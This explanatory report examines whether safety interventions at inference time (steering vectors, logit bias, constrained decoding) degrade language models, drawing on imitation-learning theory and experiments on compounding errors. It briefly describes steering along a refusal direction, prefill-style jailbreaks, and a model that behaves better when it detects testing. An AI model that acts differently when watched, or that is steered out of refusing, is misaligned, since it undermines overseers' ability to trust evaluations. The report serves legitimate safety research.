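# Do inference-time steering and logit biasing for safety push language models into unreliable states?

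## What are steering, logit bias and constrained decoding, and what counts as an unreliable state?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A sampling program picks one, and the process repeats. Developers shape the output mainly through training, which adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that define it. They can also intervene while the model runs, without changing the weights, by adding a vector to its internal state, changing the scores of particular tokens, or forbidding some continuations. Safety researchers use all three methods, partly because they avoid the expense of retraining a large model.

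Such a model may end up in situations its training rarely or never covered. Training doesn't add outside vectors to a middle layer, and few training sentences have odd openings forced by a scoring rule. The model's text might then lose coherence, its task performance might drop, or its behaviour might change in unintended ways. How serious this is depends on where the intervention acts and on how we define "unusual" and "unreliable".

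### How a model writes one token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. Each token enters the network as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer computes an update from that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. The running sum is called the residual stream. The textbook chapter *Transformers* gives a range from 12 layers in a small model to 96 or more in a large one. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation.

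The model's final matrix turns the activation of the last token into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the prompt "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The logits 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. If the sampling program draws "all", that word joins the context, and the model computes the next probabilities from "So long and thanks for all", processing the sampled word in the same way as the words in the prompt.

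Steering acts between the model's layers, while logit bias and constrained decoding act after the model has produced its logits and before it samples a token.

### Adding a vector to the activations

Activation steering changes activations while the model runs, usually by adding the same vector each time:

h' = h + m·v

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, v is the steering vector, and m is the steering strength. The usual recipe for v is a difference of averages:

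v = (mean activation on prompts of one kind) − (mean activation on prompts of a contrasting kind)

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give the example of computing a steering direction from harmful and harmless prompts. The method runs both sets through the model, records the activation of each prompt's final token at one layer, and subtracts the harmless average from the harmful one. What the two sets share should largely cancel, leaving a direction that roughly represents "this request is harmful". In a model with safety training, moving activations along such a direction can switch refusal on or off.

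Steering is arithmetically the same as a very small edit to the weights. Each layer already adds a constant vector, its bias term b, and Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Steering Works* that steering amounts to replacing b with b + m·v. The shift is the same for every input, but its effect on the output varies because the remaining layers process the whole changed activation. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) likewise describes the effect of a fixed vector as dependent on the hidden state it is added to. Practitioners commonly add the vector at every token position, so it acts on the whole response.

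One safety use of steering is in testing. A model that detects an evaluation may behave better than it otherwise would, so testers at Anthropic steered Claude 4.5 to suppress its awareness of being tested. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) reports that the model gave almost no unsafe responses in the standard tests but gave more under steering, with a misalignment rate of 8% in one trial with one vector. The reliability of steered models matters here because some of that 8% could be an artefact of the steering if the vector damages the model.

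### Changing the scores

Logit bias is a fixed amount b added to the logit of a chosen token. OpenAI offers it as a setting in its programming interface, with values from −100 to 100. The effect on the token's probability follows from the softmax. Suppose the token has logit u and probability p, and let R be the summed exponentials of all the other logits, so that p = e^u / (e^u + R). The bias multiplies the token's own exponential by e^b and leaves R as it was. Dividing top and bottom by the old total gives

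p' = p·e^b / (1 − p + p·e^b)

If p = 0.01 and b = 5, then e^b is about 148.4, the numerator is 1.484, and the denominator is 0.99 + 1.484 = 2.474. The token's probability therefore rises from 0.01 to p' ≈ 0.60. The probabilities of all other tokens are multiplied by about 0.40, so a token with probability 0.50 drops to 0.20, but the ranking among those tokens does not change.

The effect of a fixed bias depends on the token's starting probability. With b = 5, a token at 0.0001 rises only to about 0.015, while one at 0.50 rises to 0.993. Because the bias is the same at every position, a value that is barely noticeable at one can make the token almost certain at the next. In its guide to the setting, OpenAI gives the example of a bias of 5 on "microwave" in a sentence about reheating soup, which may make the model repeat the word too often, and suggests a smaller number. A bias of −100 makes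 a token practically impossible, but the model can still spell the same word with other tokens or use a substitute, such as "saucepan" when "pot" is banned.

For safety purposes a fixed bias is a blunt tool, and most proposals let the change depend on the situation. In robotics, a framework named SafeDec changes the logits of a robot model's possible actions according to whether it predicts that each action would respect a formal safety rule, as *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) describes. For text, the general term here is safety decoding, meaning any method that changes next-token probabilities during generation to make the output safer. It often draws on a second, safer model. In an earlier method called SafeDecoding, which Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, take as their starting point, the new score of a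 token x is

F(x) = P(x) + α·(P_safe(x) − P(x))

where P and P_safe are the probabilities from the original and the safer model. The method computes F only for tokens that rank high in both models, and then rescales the scores into probabilities. At α = 0 the original model's probabilities stand, at α = 1 the safer model's replace them, and above 1 the formula overshoots both.

Wang and colleagues wanted to use a safer model with 1.1 billion parameters to guide Llama-2-13B-chat, so that the larger model would stop even if an attacker had written the first words of a harmful answer for it. When they used the small model directly in the formula, a high α sharply lowered the larger model's scores on school mathematics, and a low α gave too little protection. Their method therefore switches between two ways of combining the models, depending on how often the models agree.

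Constrained decoding excludes tokens entirely, which no finite bias can do. At each step, a program checks which tokens could legally continue the text, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the rest to sum to one. This is the logit-bias formula with b set to minus infinity for the excluded tokens. In *Decode-Time Grammars*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that the guarantee applies only to the possible outputs, not to the model's preferences. Their example is code that refers to things that do not exist. At one point in a program by the small model Qwen3-0.6B, an ordinary grammar allowed 32,451 possible first tokens for a name, and the model produced a name that had not been declared. The stricter mask allowed only names already declared in the program, which prevented the error without adding to the model's knowledge.

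*AGDecode* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) uses constrained decoding for safety, ruling out certain crashes as a model writes C programs. Its example is a function that reserves memory and immediately stores 16 / num in it. If the reservation failed, the program writes to an invalid address, and if num is zero, it divides by zero. No later line can repair either fault. The system translates the unfinished program into logical constraints, and an automatic solver checks whether any safe completion remains. When the solver cannot decide, the system either rejects the token or continues and checks again later.

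### What "off-distribution" can mean

Researchers use "off-distribution" for anything unlike what the model met in training, and in this setting that covers three separate things.

"Unreliable state" can refer to the model's activations. A vector added at a middle layer may produce a combination of numbers that ordinary text never produces there. Mishra and colleagues proved a version of this. The possible prompts are countable, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and a steered activation has zero probability of matching one exactly. This is only weak evidence of unreliability, because the same argument applies to a shift far too small to change a single word, and an activation close to one of those points may be just as reliable. The distance between a steered activation and the activation manifold, the region that ordinary text occupies, matters more.

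"State" can also refer to the text so far. Logit bias and constraints don't change the current activations, only which token is selected. If a bias makes the model write "microwave" instead of "pan", the next activations are the ones it would compute for that text however the word got there. In the terms of Mishra and colleagues, the activations always match some prompt, though the text itself may be odd. During pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, it always continues from the correct history rather than its own earlier guesses, which Jurafsky and Martin call teacher forcing. A forced token can therefore lead to a context with few parallels in the training text, where another mistake is perhaps more likely, an idea known as compounding error. Steering changes activations directly, but it also has this indirect effect because the words a steered model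 writes become part of the context.

The remaining meaning concerns the distribution of whole outputs. Each output may look normal when read alone, but across a thousand samples, different texts may appear in proportions quite unlike the model's own. Constrained decoding is the main case. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) notes that most systems mask tokens by looking only at the text so far. Rescaling the remaining probabilities after each mask can favour openings that seldom lead to a good ending.

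### What counts as unreliable

The most obvious kind of unreliability is incoherent text. Xu and colleagues illustrate it with a request for a short restaurant review that yields "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##". Lost ability is harder to spot, because a model can write fluently while making more arithmetic mistakes or ignoring instructions. An intervention can also affect other behaviour unpredictably, as when a vector meant to change one trait also changes another that nobody was measuring. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) groups the side effects of steering similarly, into language quality, task capabilities, and safety and reliability.

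A model can be reliable in some of these ways but not in others. According to the summary in *STR* (2026), Goyal and Daumé found steered models that kept their general abilities and still refused ordinary harmful requests, but had become easier to break with adversarial prompts. Tests of fluency and skill would not have revealed this weakness. There is also no simple way to predict such effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) cites earlier work finding that the similarity between two steering vectors is a poor guide to the outcome, and instead trains a separate predictor for interactions among 67 behaviours in three models.

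A behaviour can change abruptly and still be predictable, at least when it is the one the researcher set out to steer. Bigelow and colleagues found that a small increase in steering strength, or a few more examples in the prompt, could abruptly flip Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to questions about its personality. Their fitted model still predicted the answers at steering strengths left out of the fit, with a correlation of 0.98.

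An unusual output or activation doesn't by itself show that a model is in an unreliable state, because any effective intervention changes how probable some texts are. When steering turns compliance into refusal, it is meant to produce a text that the original model was unlikely to write, and that refusal may be clear and correct. Xu and colleagues account for this by measuring preference, the lean towards the target concept, separately from utility, the ability to give a coherent answer to the request. For example, a positive review and a negative one can be equally good reviews. For a matched pair of answers, one with the concept and one with its opposite, they treat each answer's probability as the product of preference and utility. The ratio of the two probabilities then gives the preference, and their sum gives the utility. The distinction between an intended change in preference and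 a damaging fall in utility is sound, although the sum is only a proxy for competence, since it counts just two prewritten answers out of all the acceptable ones.

Altering a network's activations can also push them away from their natural distribution. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, examined several methods of doing this, including one that adds a mean difference, and found that all of them caused such shifts. Some shifts, which they call harmless, have no effect. For example, if the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the added vector δ satisfies Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) = Wh and the layer's output is unchanged. Other shifts of the same size, which they call pernicious, can activate pathways in the network that ordinary inputs leave inactive.

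The distance between altered and natural activations does not seem to be enough to show whether an intervention worked through a pathway that normal prompts never use. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways of this kind in four models of up to 7 billion parameters, so they knew which interventions had succeeded through them. They then tested whether an altered activation's distance from its natural neighbours could identify those interventions. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance, and neither scored above 0.62 on any task. The interventions that worked through a planted pathway often produced activations closer to natural ones than the others did.

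Liu and Chen asked whether an answer comes from the model's usual mechanism, which is not quite the same as whether its text can be trusted. Planted pathways may also be more common in their test than anything similar is in practice. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual units working outside their normal range, but in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30% for one optimised intervention on a grammar task.

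## Does imitation-learning theory predict that small interventions compound?

The idea that one odd token makes further mistakes more likely comes from imitation learning, the study of programs that learn a task by copying an expert. Its simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats each of the expert's recorded decisions as a separate training example. A driving program, for instance, learns to predict how a human driver turned the wheel at each recorded moment. Such programs can slowly drift off the road, because recordings of a driver who stays in lane don't show how to get back into it.

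Next-token training has the same form as imitation learning. The situation is the text so far, the decision is the next token, and the expert is whoever wrote the training text. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) showed that teacher forcing minimises the same loss as behaviour cloning, apart from a constant.

### How a small error rate can cost the square of the length

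Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed the problem in 2010. Suppose an imitator makes a mistake at one step in 10,000 while it stays in situations that the expert's recordings cover. If each mistake is isolated, a 500-step run contains 0.05 wrong steps on average. If the first mistake instead takes the imitator somewhere no recording covers, and it gets every later step wrong, the average rises to about 12. Doubling the run to 1,000 steps doubles the first average to 0.1 but nearly quadruples the second, to about 48.

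Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the general bound, which holds up to a constant factor:

regret ≤ R·H·L

Regret is the expert's average reward minus the imitator's. H is the horizon, the number of steps in a run, and R is the largest total reward possible in a run. L is the average rate at which the imitator's action differs from the expert's in situations the expert reaches. Over H steps, the chance of at least one mistake is at most H·L, and mistakes can reduce a run's reward by at most R, so regret is at most H·L·R. If each step is worth up to one point, then R = H and the bound grows as H²·L. Ross and Bagnell also built a three-state example in which regret grows this fast.

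In 2011 Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy called DAgger. The half-trained imitator acts, the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action, and those labels join the training data. The imitator is thus trained to recover from its own mistakes. How much this helps depends on the task's recoverability, μ, which is the most harm a single wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For the same amount of data, DAgger's regret is of order μ·H, while cloning's is of order R·H. A misspelt word in an essay does little harm if the rest is good, so μ is small. In the C function that Maghera and colleagues used as an example, writing to an invalid address ruins the program whatever follows, so μ is as large as R and DAgger's bound is no better than cloning's.

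### Why the training loss matters

Foster and colleagues found that the H² result depends on how the imitator learns. The 2010 analysis counts disagreements with the expert. Language models minimise the logarithmic loss, which charges log(1/p) when the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next. Added up over a text, these charges equal the log of one over the probability of the whole text. Training therefore fits the distribution of entire sequences, although it works token by token. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ

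regret ≤ 8R·ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of recorded runs and |Π| is the number of candidate policies the learner chooses from. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.) H doesn't appear.

The proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. The imitator and the expert pass through the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere in a run is the same whichever one we follow. Unfamiliar situations can arise only after the first disagreement, and the proof counts the loss from them as the full R. The imitator does well because it rarely leaves the expert's path, and the proof doesn't require it to be able to return.

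The result requires three conditions. The candidate policies must include the expert's own (realizability). The total reward must stay bounded as runs get longer, as when a whole answer gets a single score; if each step earns a point, regret grows in proportion to H. The policy must also share its parameters across steps, as a transformer does, so that longer runs don't multiply the number of candidates. Under these conditions DAgger cannot, in general, improve on plain cloning, though Foster and colleagues constructed cases where it helps for other reasons. In one, the expert's first move is very hard to copy, but learning to correct a poor first move at the second step is much easier.

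Ordinary text fits these conditions badly because writers don't always continue a sentence in the same way. For an expert that acts partly at random, the theory guarantees only that regret shrinks as 1/√n rather than 1/n. If there is also a reward at every step, the learner may need on the order of H² recorded runs, whichever imitation method it uses.

Realizability is doubtful too, since no model of limited size can represent the exact distribution of text on the internet. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) dropped this assumption and measured error over whole texts by squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Even when some available model has a squared distance of only ε² from the true distribution, next-token training can produce one whose squared distance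 is of order ε²·H, up to the maximum possible distance. Every objective that adds up losses token by token, including those used in DAgger-style training, has this weakness in the worst case. Another estimator avoids it in principle but is impractical to compute.

Foster and colleagues' experiments gave mixed results. With a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, they varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and found no significant rise in regret; in the game it fell. Their text task was to complete strings of three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closes in the right order. A small six-layer transformer served as the expert, and a second one with the same architecture imitated it. In this task, regret rose with the horizon when the number of examples stayed fixed. They attributed this to longer strings requiring a more complex policy, and a rough measure of the expert network's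 complexity also increased with the horizon. That is consistent with the theory, but the measure is indirect evidence, and bracket strings are very different from prose.

### Do language models compound their own errors?

Researchers in text generation have long called this problem exposure bias, the mismatch between training on correct histories and generating from one's own. Arora and colleagues tried to measure its effect in the 117-million-parameter GPT-2, using a version fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles as a stand-in for the expert. They gave the model 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each and let it extend each one to a total of up to 512 tokens. They compared its accumulated error with a floor, the error it would have accumulated if its error rate had stayed the same as on human text.

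The excess over that floor was 61% with greedy decoding, where the model always takes its most probable token, and 70% with beam search, which keeps several high-probability continuations in play. It was 39% with ordinary sampling and 25% when the probabilities were somewhat flattened before sampling. The excess grew almost in proportion to length, as the theory predicts for compounding errors, but it was far smaller than the theoretical worst case. At 512 tokens, the worst case is about 500 times the floor, while the model's error with greedy decoding was about 1.6 times the floor. The stand-in expert evaluates strange text poorly, since its training data contained little of it.

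Arora and colleagues used the same weights in every condition and varied only the rule for choosing tokens, which was enough to change how much error accumulated. Their comparison is relevant to logit changes, which also affect token choice without changing the weights. They also found that perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts human text, barely reflected the accumulation. It correlated at 0.9997 with error per step on human text but at only 0.40 with error per token in text the model generated. A developer who checks an intervention only on human-written passages could therefore miss this kind of error accumulation.

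Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. On each turn, the model was given one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. This drop does not in itself show that errors compound, because a model that was right 95.5% of the time on every turn, regardless of what happened on earlier turns, would also have a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

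Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if it updated the previous total correctly. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. They call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes. Larger models were more accurate after a long, correct history, and some with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. They still became less accurate when the history contained errors.

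The effect disappeared in Qwen3 when thinking mode was on, which makes the model reason at length before each answer. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to complete the task instead of continuing the pattern in the context, or that the models may have ignored the old answers, since their reasoning never referred to them. Deleting older turns from the context also helped models without thinking mode, which fits the second explanation. Asking models to check their earlier work gave mixed results.

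The task is artificial, but similar failures seem to occur in more realistic ones. The same researchers read through annotated failures of AI agents and judged that about 20% of those on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on the shopping task WebShop and 48% on the household task ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These are estimates from a manual search, and people can often disagree about which step was the mistake.

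*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) followed this up with a 400-step bookkeeping task for Qwen3-8B without thinking mode. At each step, the model had to add one to a counter, process a new record and recognise any record it had seen before. Over 20 runs, the model never miscounted in 8,000 steps. Errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.0019 per step in the first half to 0.011 in the second, partly because the later duplicates lay further back and partly because the model increasingly reported new records as old ones. Long runs can therefore degrade one ability without affecting another.

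In another experiment Serval changed the counter in the model's own previous answer to ten more than its true value. In all 20 runs the model was still counting from the wrong number 16 to 20 steps later. This is the simplest form of the unrecoverable mistake in the 2010 argument, because one altered token made every later counter wrong. But the error stayed at ten rather than growing, because the model kept adding one correctly. When a reminder of the true value came before every message, all 20 runs returned to the true value within two steps.

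The intervention in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) most closely resembles forcing a token. Jia and Mu took questions that a model had answered correctly with written reasoning, corrupted one step of that reasoning, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B-IT ended with a wrong answer in 27.8% of 21,238 continuations. The rate was 3.9% on school mathematics, 22.3% on a broad test of knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks, although human annotators disputed some of the labels in that last group.

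The type of corruption mattered much less than the difficulty of the task. Wrong numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases on a harder arithmetic task, while misleading sentences led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of cases on school mathematics. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the reasoning of a model trained with reinforcement learning, carried fewer errors through to the answer. A model's ability to recover from a bad token seems to depend on how much the solution relies on that token.

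### From errors to deliberate interventions

These results all concern an imitator's errors, which more training data can make rarer. A safety intervention is a deliberate change that usually acts at every step, and more data doesn't weaken a fixed mask or a steering vector. We can still use the theory by treating the original model as the expert and the modified model as its imitator. The intervention then determines L, the rate at which the two disagree. At a disagreement rate of 1% over 500 tokens, H·L is 5, so the bound R·H·L is 5R, which is uninformative because a run can't lose more than R.

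A better way to track a persistent change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution has moved from another. If P is the original model's distribution over whole texts and Q the modified model's, the chain rule splits the divergence into steps:

KL(Q‖P) = Σₜ E_Q[ KL( Q(next token | text so far) ‖ P(next token | text so far) ) ]

The average, E_Q, runs over texts that the modified model writes. Suppose a rule removes tokens holding 1% of the total probability at each step. Rescaling multiplies every remaining probability by 1/0.99, so each step adds −ln 0.99, or about 0.01005, to the divergence. Over 500 steps the total is 5.03 nats (the unit for divergence in natural logarithms). The modified model writes only texts without the removed tokens, and the original model would produce such a text with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.66%.

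That measures how far the output departs from what the model usually writes, not whether the output is worse. If the intervention removes curly quotation marks but leaves straight ones available, a reader loses nothing. The original model could also have written any text that remains possible, and each choice along the way would have been almost as likely.

A rule that acts only once, where the banned tokens hold 99.34% of the probability, produces the same total of 5.03 nats. The model must then continue from a token it would hardly ever have chosen, which seems far more likely to cause trouble. But a good refusal can be just as improbable. If a model would refuse a dangerous request once in 152 attempts, an intervention that always selects one of those refusals also produces a total of about 5 nats.

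Logit bias can produce the same total divergence in far fewer tokens. In the earlier example, a bias of 5 raised a token's probability from 1% to 60%. The divergence at that step is 5 × 0.60 − ln 2.474, or about 2.1 nats, so three such steps add more divergence than the mask does over 500 tokens.

Rohatgi and colleagues give an inequality that limits how much such departures can reduce quality. If quality is scored from 0 to 1, the average score under one distribution can be lower than the average under another by at most the Hellinger distance between them. For the 1% mask, that distance is about 1.36. A score can't fall by more than 1, so the inequality doesn't rule out any outcome from no loss to total loss.

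A bound based on recoverability is more informative. With the mask in place, the original model would have chosen a removed token about five times in 500 steps. If replacing one token lowers the answer's value by at most μ when the original model then continues, the total loss is at most about 5μ. The danger therefore depends more on how much value each replacement loses than on the number of replacements. μ is close to zero for punctuation, but it may be most of the answer's value for a single token that opens a wrong line of reasoning, as the hard tasks in Jia and Mu's experiment suggest.

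Divergence can accumulate without compounding. A fixed intervention moves the model further from its original distribution as the text gets longer because it acts more often, and under steady conditions that growth is linear. Compounding would require the divergence added at each step to grow. If the mask pushed the text towards passages where the banned tokens held 5% of the probability instead of 1%, each step would add about 0.051 nats, five times as much as at the start. Whether this happens is an empirical question about the model and the intervention. Imitation-learning theory shows that it can happen, and the H² example shows how severe it could be, but neither shows that it should be expected.

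### Do pretraining and reinforcement learning teach recovery?

DAgger trains the learner on situations it gets into itself, each paired with a competent response. Pretraining provides many of these situations, since web text is full of typing errors, false starts and bad arguments. But it trains the model to continue each text as its author did, and a text with several errors often goes on to contain more. Sinha and colleagues offer much the same explanation for self-conditioning. It would also explain why increasing model size doesn't eliminate self-conditioning, since larger models are better at matching their context.

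Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs comes closer to DAgger because the model has to continue from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes. The model is rewarded for ending well, but the reward doesn't identify the right next step along the way. Training also usually starts from a clean prompt, so it covers errors the model tends to make by itself, which may not resemble the ones an outside intervention introduces.

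Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, tested this directly with small models. They placed wrong answers in the conversation and compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a version whose training prompts also contained wrong answers. After three wrong answers, Gemma-2-2B scored 55% on a set of school science questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 71%, and training with wrong answers in the prompts raised it to 88%. When the user suggested a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-3B scored 72% before either kind of training, 14% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 92% after training with wrong answers in the prompts.

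Averaged over models and tasks, training with errors beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 43% when the errors appeared as the model's own and by 60% when they came from the user. The benefit carried over to question sets outside the training data. The training did not reliably help models correct their own real errors over several attempts, perhaps because a model that fails a problem on its own needs more than the ability to ignore a bad answer.

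Errors in the context can mislead reasoning models too. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 of them one or two incorrect solutions and told them to check each before solving the problem afresh. On competition mathematics, most open-weight models' accuracy fell by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. One 2024 contest had a harder set of only ten questions, on which GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18% after seeing a single wrong draft. GPT-5 went from 88.8% to 88.1% on that set, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.8%.

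Warning the models that the draft was wrong did not restore the lost accuracy. In a number puzzle, the models' new solutions were closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions they produced without seeing it. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own work, its accuracy fell from round to round, while the accuracy of a majority vote over independent attempts improved.

This seems to conflict with Sinha and colleagues' finding that thinking removes self-conditioning, but the tasks differ. In the running-total task, a thinking model could work out each update without looking at its past answers, whereas Cheng and colleagues required the model to read the faulty draft closely. Thinking may help mainly by letting a model ignore bad text. If so, it offers less protection against an intervention that alters the reasoning itself, because the model still relies on the reasoning tokens.

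Hormann and Sokolov (2021), in *Fixing exposure bias with imitation learning needs powerful oracles*, applied DAgger's approach to text more literally, and their results show why the expert matters. They trained a German–English translation model on corrections to its own partial translations. The expert supplying the corrections was an older kind of translation system that could consult the reference translation. Starting from scratch, this system beat the model by more than 25 points on BLEU, a standard score for overlap with a reference. When it had to continue an imperfect partial translation, its score fell by more than 20 points, and training on its corrections left the model no better than before (34.1 against 34.3). A strong current language model would probably make a better corrector, but it would also need to continue well from the odd states that an intervention creates.

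Even a model that has learned to recover can do so only if the intervention leaves it able to. After a single forced token, the original model generates the rest of the text and can correct it. A permanent mask may block the words it would use to do that, and a steering vector changes the activations from which it would compute the correction. Recovery is also not always what the developer wants, because a model that quickly returns to its usual behaviour after a forced opening may also return to the harmful answer that the opening was supposed to prevent.

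## Does steering move activations outside the range the model learned?

Unlike a forced token, a steering vector changes the activations directly. The later layers learned to process activations that came from text, so they may handle steered activations badly, depending on how these differ from ordinary ones.

### Why no prompt produces a steered activation

To prove that a steered activation has zero probability of matching any prompt's, Mishra and colleagues compared two activations at a time.

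The squared distance g between the steered activation from one prompt and the ordinary activation from another is zero exactly when the two match. If the functions inside the model's layers are real-analytic, as tanh and GELU are, then g is a real-analytic function of the model's weights and the steering vector, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, as x² − 1 is zero at only two points on a line. One case where g is not zero therefore rules out the first possibility. Setting the steering vector to zero provides such a case, because g is then the squared distance between the ordinary activations of two different prompts, which Nikolaou and colleagues had already shown almost never coincide. The steered and ordinary activations therefore match with probability zero when the model's weights and the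 steering vector are drawn at random.

This covers one pair of prompts, but there are only countably many pairs, and countably many events of probability zero have a combined probability of zero. Nikolaou and colleagues also showed that the activations of different prompts stay distinct after a finite number of training steps, which extends the result from random models to trained ones.

But real steering vectors aren't random. A difference of means is computed from the model's own activations, so it changes with the weights. Mishra and colleagues showed that steering with such a vector doesn't always produce another prompt's activation. The vector is a sum of real-analytic functions, so g is still real-analytic, and they only had to construct weights for which g is not zero. In one construction, every layer passes its input through unchanged, and the input depends only on a token's position.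 If the steered token is at position i and the other prompt's token is at position k, a match would require every prompt in one contrasting set to have exactly k tokens and every prompt in the other to have exactly i.

The proof assumes that the prompts in these sets vary in length and that no position has the same token in every prompt of a set. Chat prompts usually violate the second assumption because they open with the same template tokens. But the proof uses this assumption only to rule out a coincidence, so the result probably holds without it.

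A researcher could also choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but Mishra and colleagues proved that the same vector almost surely fails at the next token. In the position-only model, where Pⱼ is the activation at position j, adding Pₖ − Pᵢ moves position i onto position k. Moving position i+1 onto position k+1 takes Pₖ₊₁ − Pᵢ₊₁, which is almost always a different vector. Matching a whole response would therefore take a new vector at each token, whereas steering normally adds the same one throughout.

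### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns only exact equality, so it applies even to shifts too small to affect the output. New activations are also common in ordinary use, because different prompts almost never share an activation. Models usually handle new sentences well, even though these produce activations that the model has never computed.

The theorem implies little about harm, because it applies equally at a steering strength that breaks a model and at one that doesn't. In the paper's experiments, one steering vector gave models an "evil" persona, and earlier work had recommended a strength of 2. Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct worked at that strength, but Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and gemma-3-1b-it produced garbage, so the researchers used a strength of 1 for those two.

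Mishra and colleagues do not establish how close steered activations come to natural ones. They note that their proof doesn't cover quantization, which rounds a model's numbers to fewer digits and could in principle make a steered activation exactly match a natural one. Their experiments on a 4-bit version of the Llama model gave similar results.

Those experiments used an algorithm called SipIt to search for matching prompts. It tries tokens from the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the given activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. SipIt recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations in all three small models, but with steered activations it found no match for even the first token of any of the 20 test prompts in any model.

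The researchers then picked the nearest token at each position instead of requiring a match. This usually rebuilt the original prompt exactly or with minor differences, and the model answered the rebuilt prompt as it would without steering. In Llama, the nearest prompt was still close to the original at high steering strengths.

This may seem to show that steering leaves activations close to where they started, but a steered activation can be far from its starting point and still have no closer neighbour. Suppose steering moves h to h + m·v, and another token would have produced h + d. The other token's activation is nearer only if

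2m(v·d) > |d|²

where v·d is the dot product, which is large when v and d point the same way. If no alternative token lies in the direction of v, the original stays nearest however strong the steering is. SipIt swaps one token at a time after a fixed beginning, while the steering vector came from differences between whole prompts, so it isn't surprising that no swap pointed the same way. A reworded prompt of another length might come closer, and this search could not find one.

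### Relating damage to distance

Xu and colleagues offer a theory of how damage grows with steering strength, based on their distinction between preference and utility. They put both on a log-odds scale. If P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of the two prewritten answers, one with the target concept and one with its opposite, then

preference log-odds = ln(P₊ / P₋)

utility log-odds = ln((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

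Suppose P₊ = 0.02 and P₋ = 0.06, which gives a preference of −1.10 and a utility of −2.44. Steering that swaps the two probabilities raises preference to 1.10 and leaves utility unchanged. Steering that changes them to 0.0009 and 0.0001 raises preference to 2.20, but utility falls to −6.91, because nearly all the probability has gone to other texts.

Their explanation is the activation-manifold hypothesis, which has two parts. Activations from inputs that the model handles well lie on or near a low-dimensional region, and the later layers decode an activation less reliably the further it is from that region. Validity, D(m), is the average reliability at steering strength m, on a scale from 0 to 1. They chose this form for it:

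D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−p)

Here m₀ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the manifold, L sets how far steering can go before validity drops noticeably, and p sets how quickly it then drops. Each of these has one value for positive strengths and another for negative ones. The theory then predicts

preference log-odds = (α·m + β)·D(m) + b

utility log-odds = β′·D(m) + b′

where α measures how well the steering vector lines up with the concept, and the other letters are constants.

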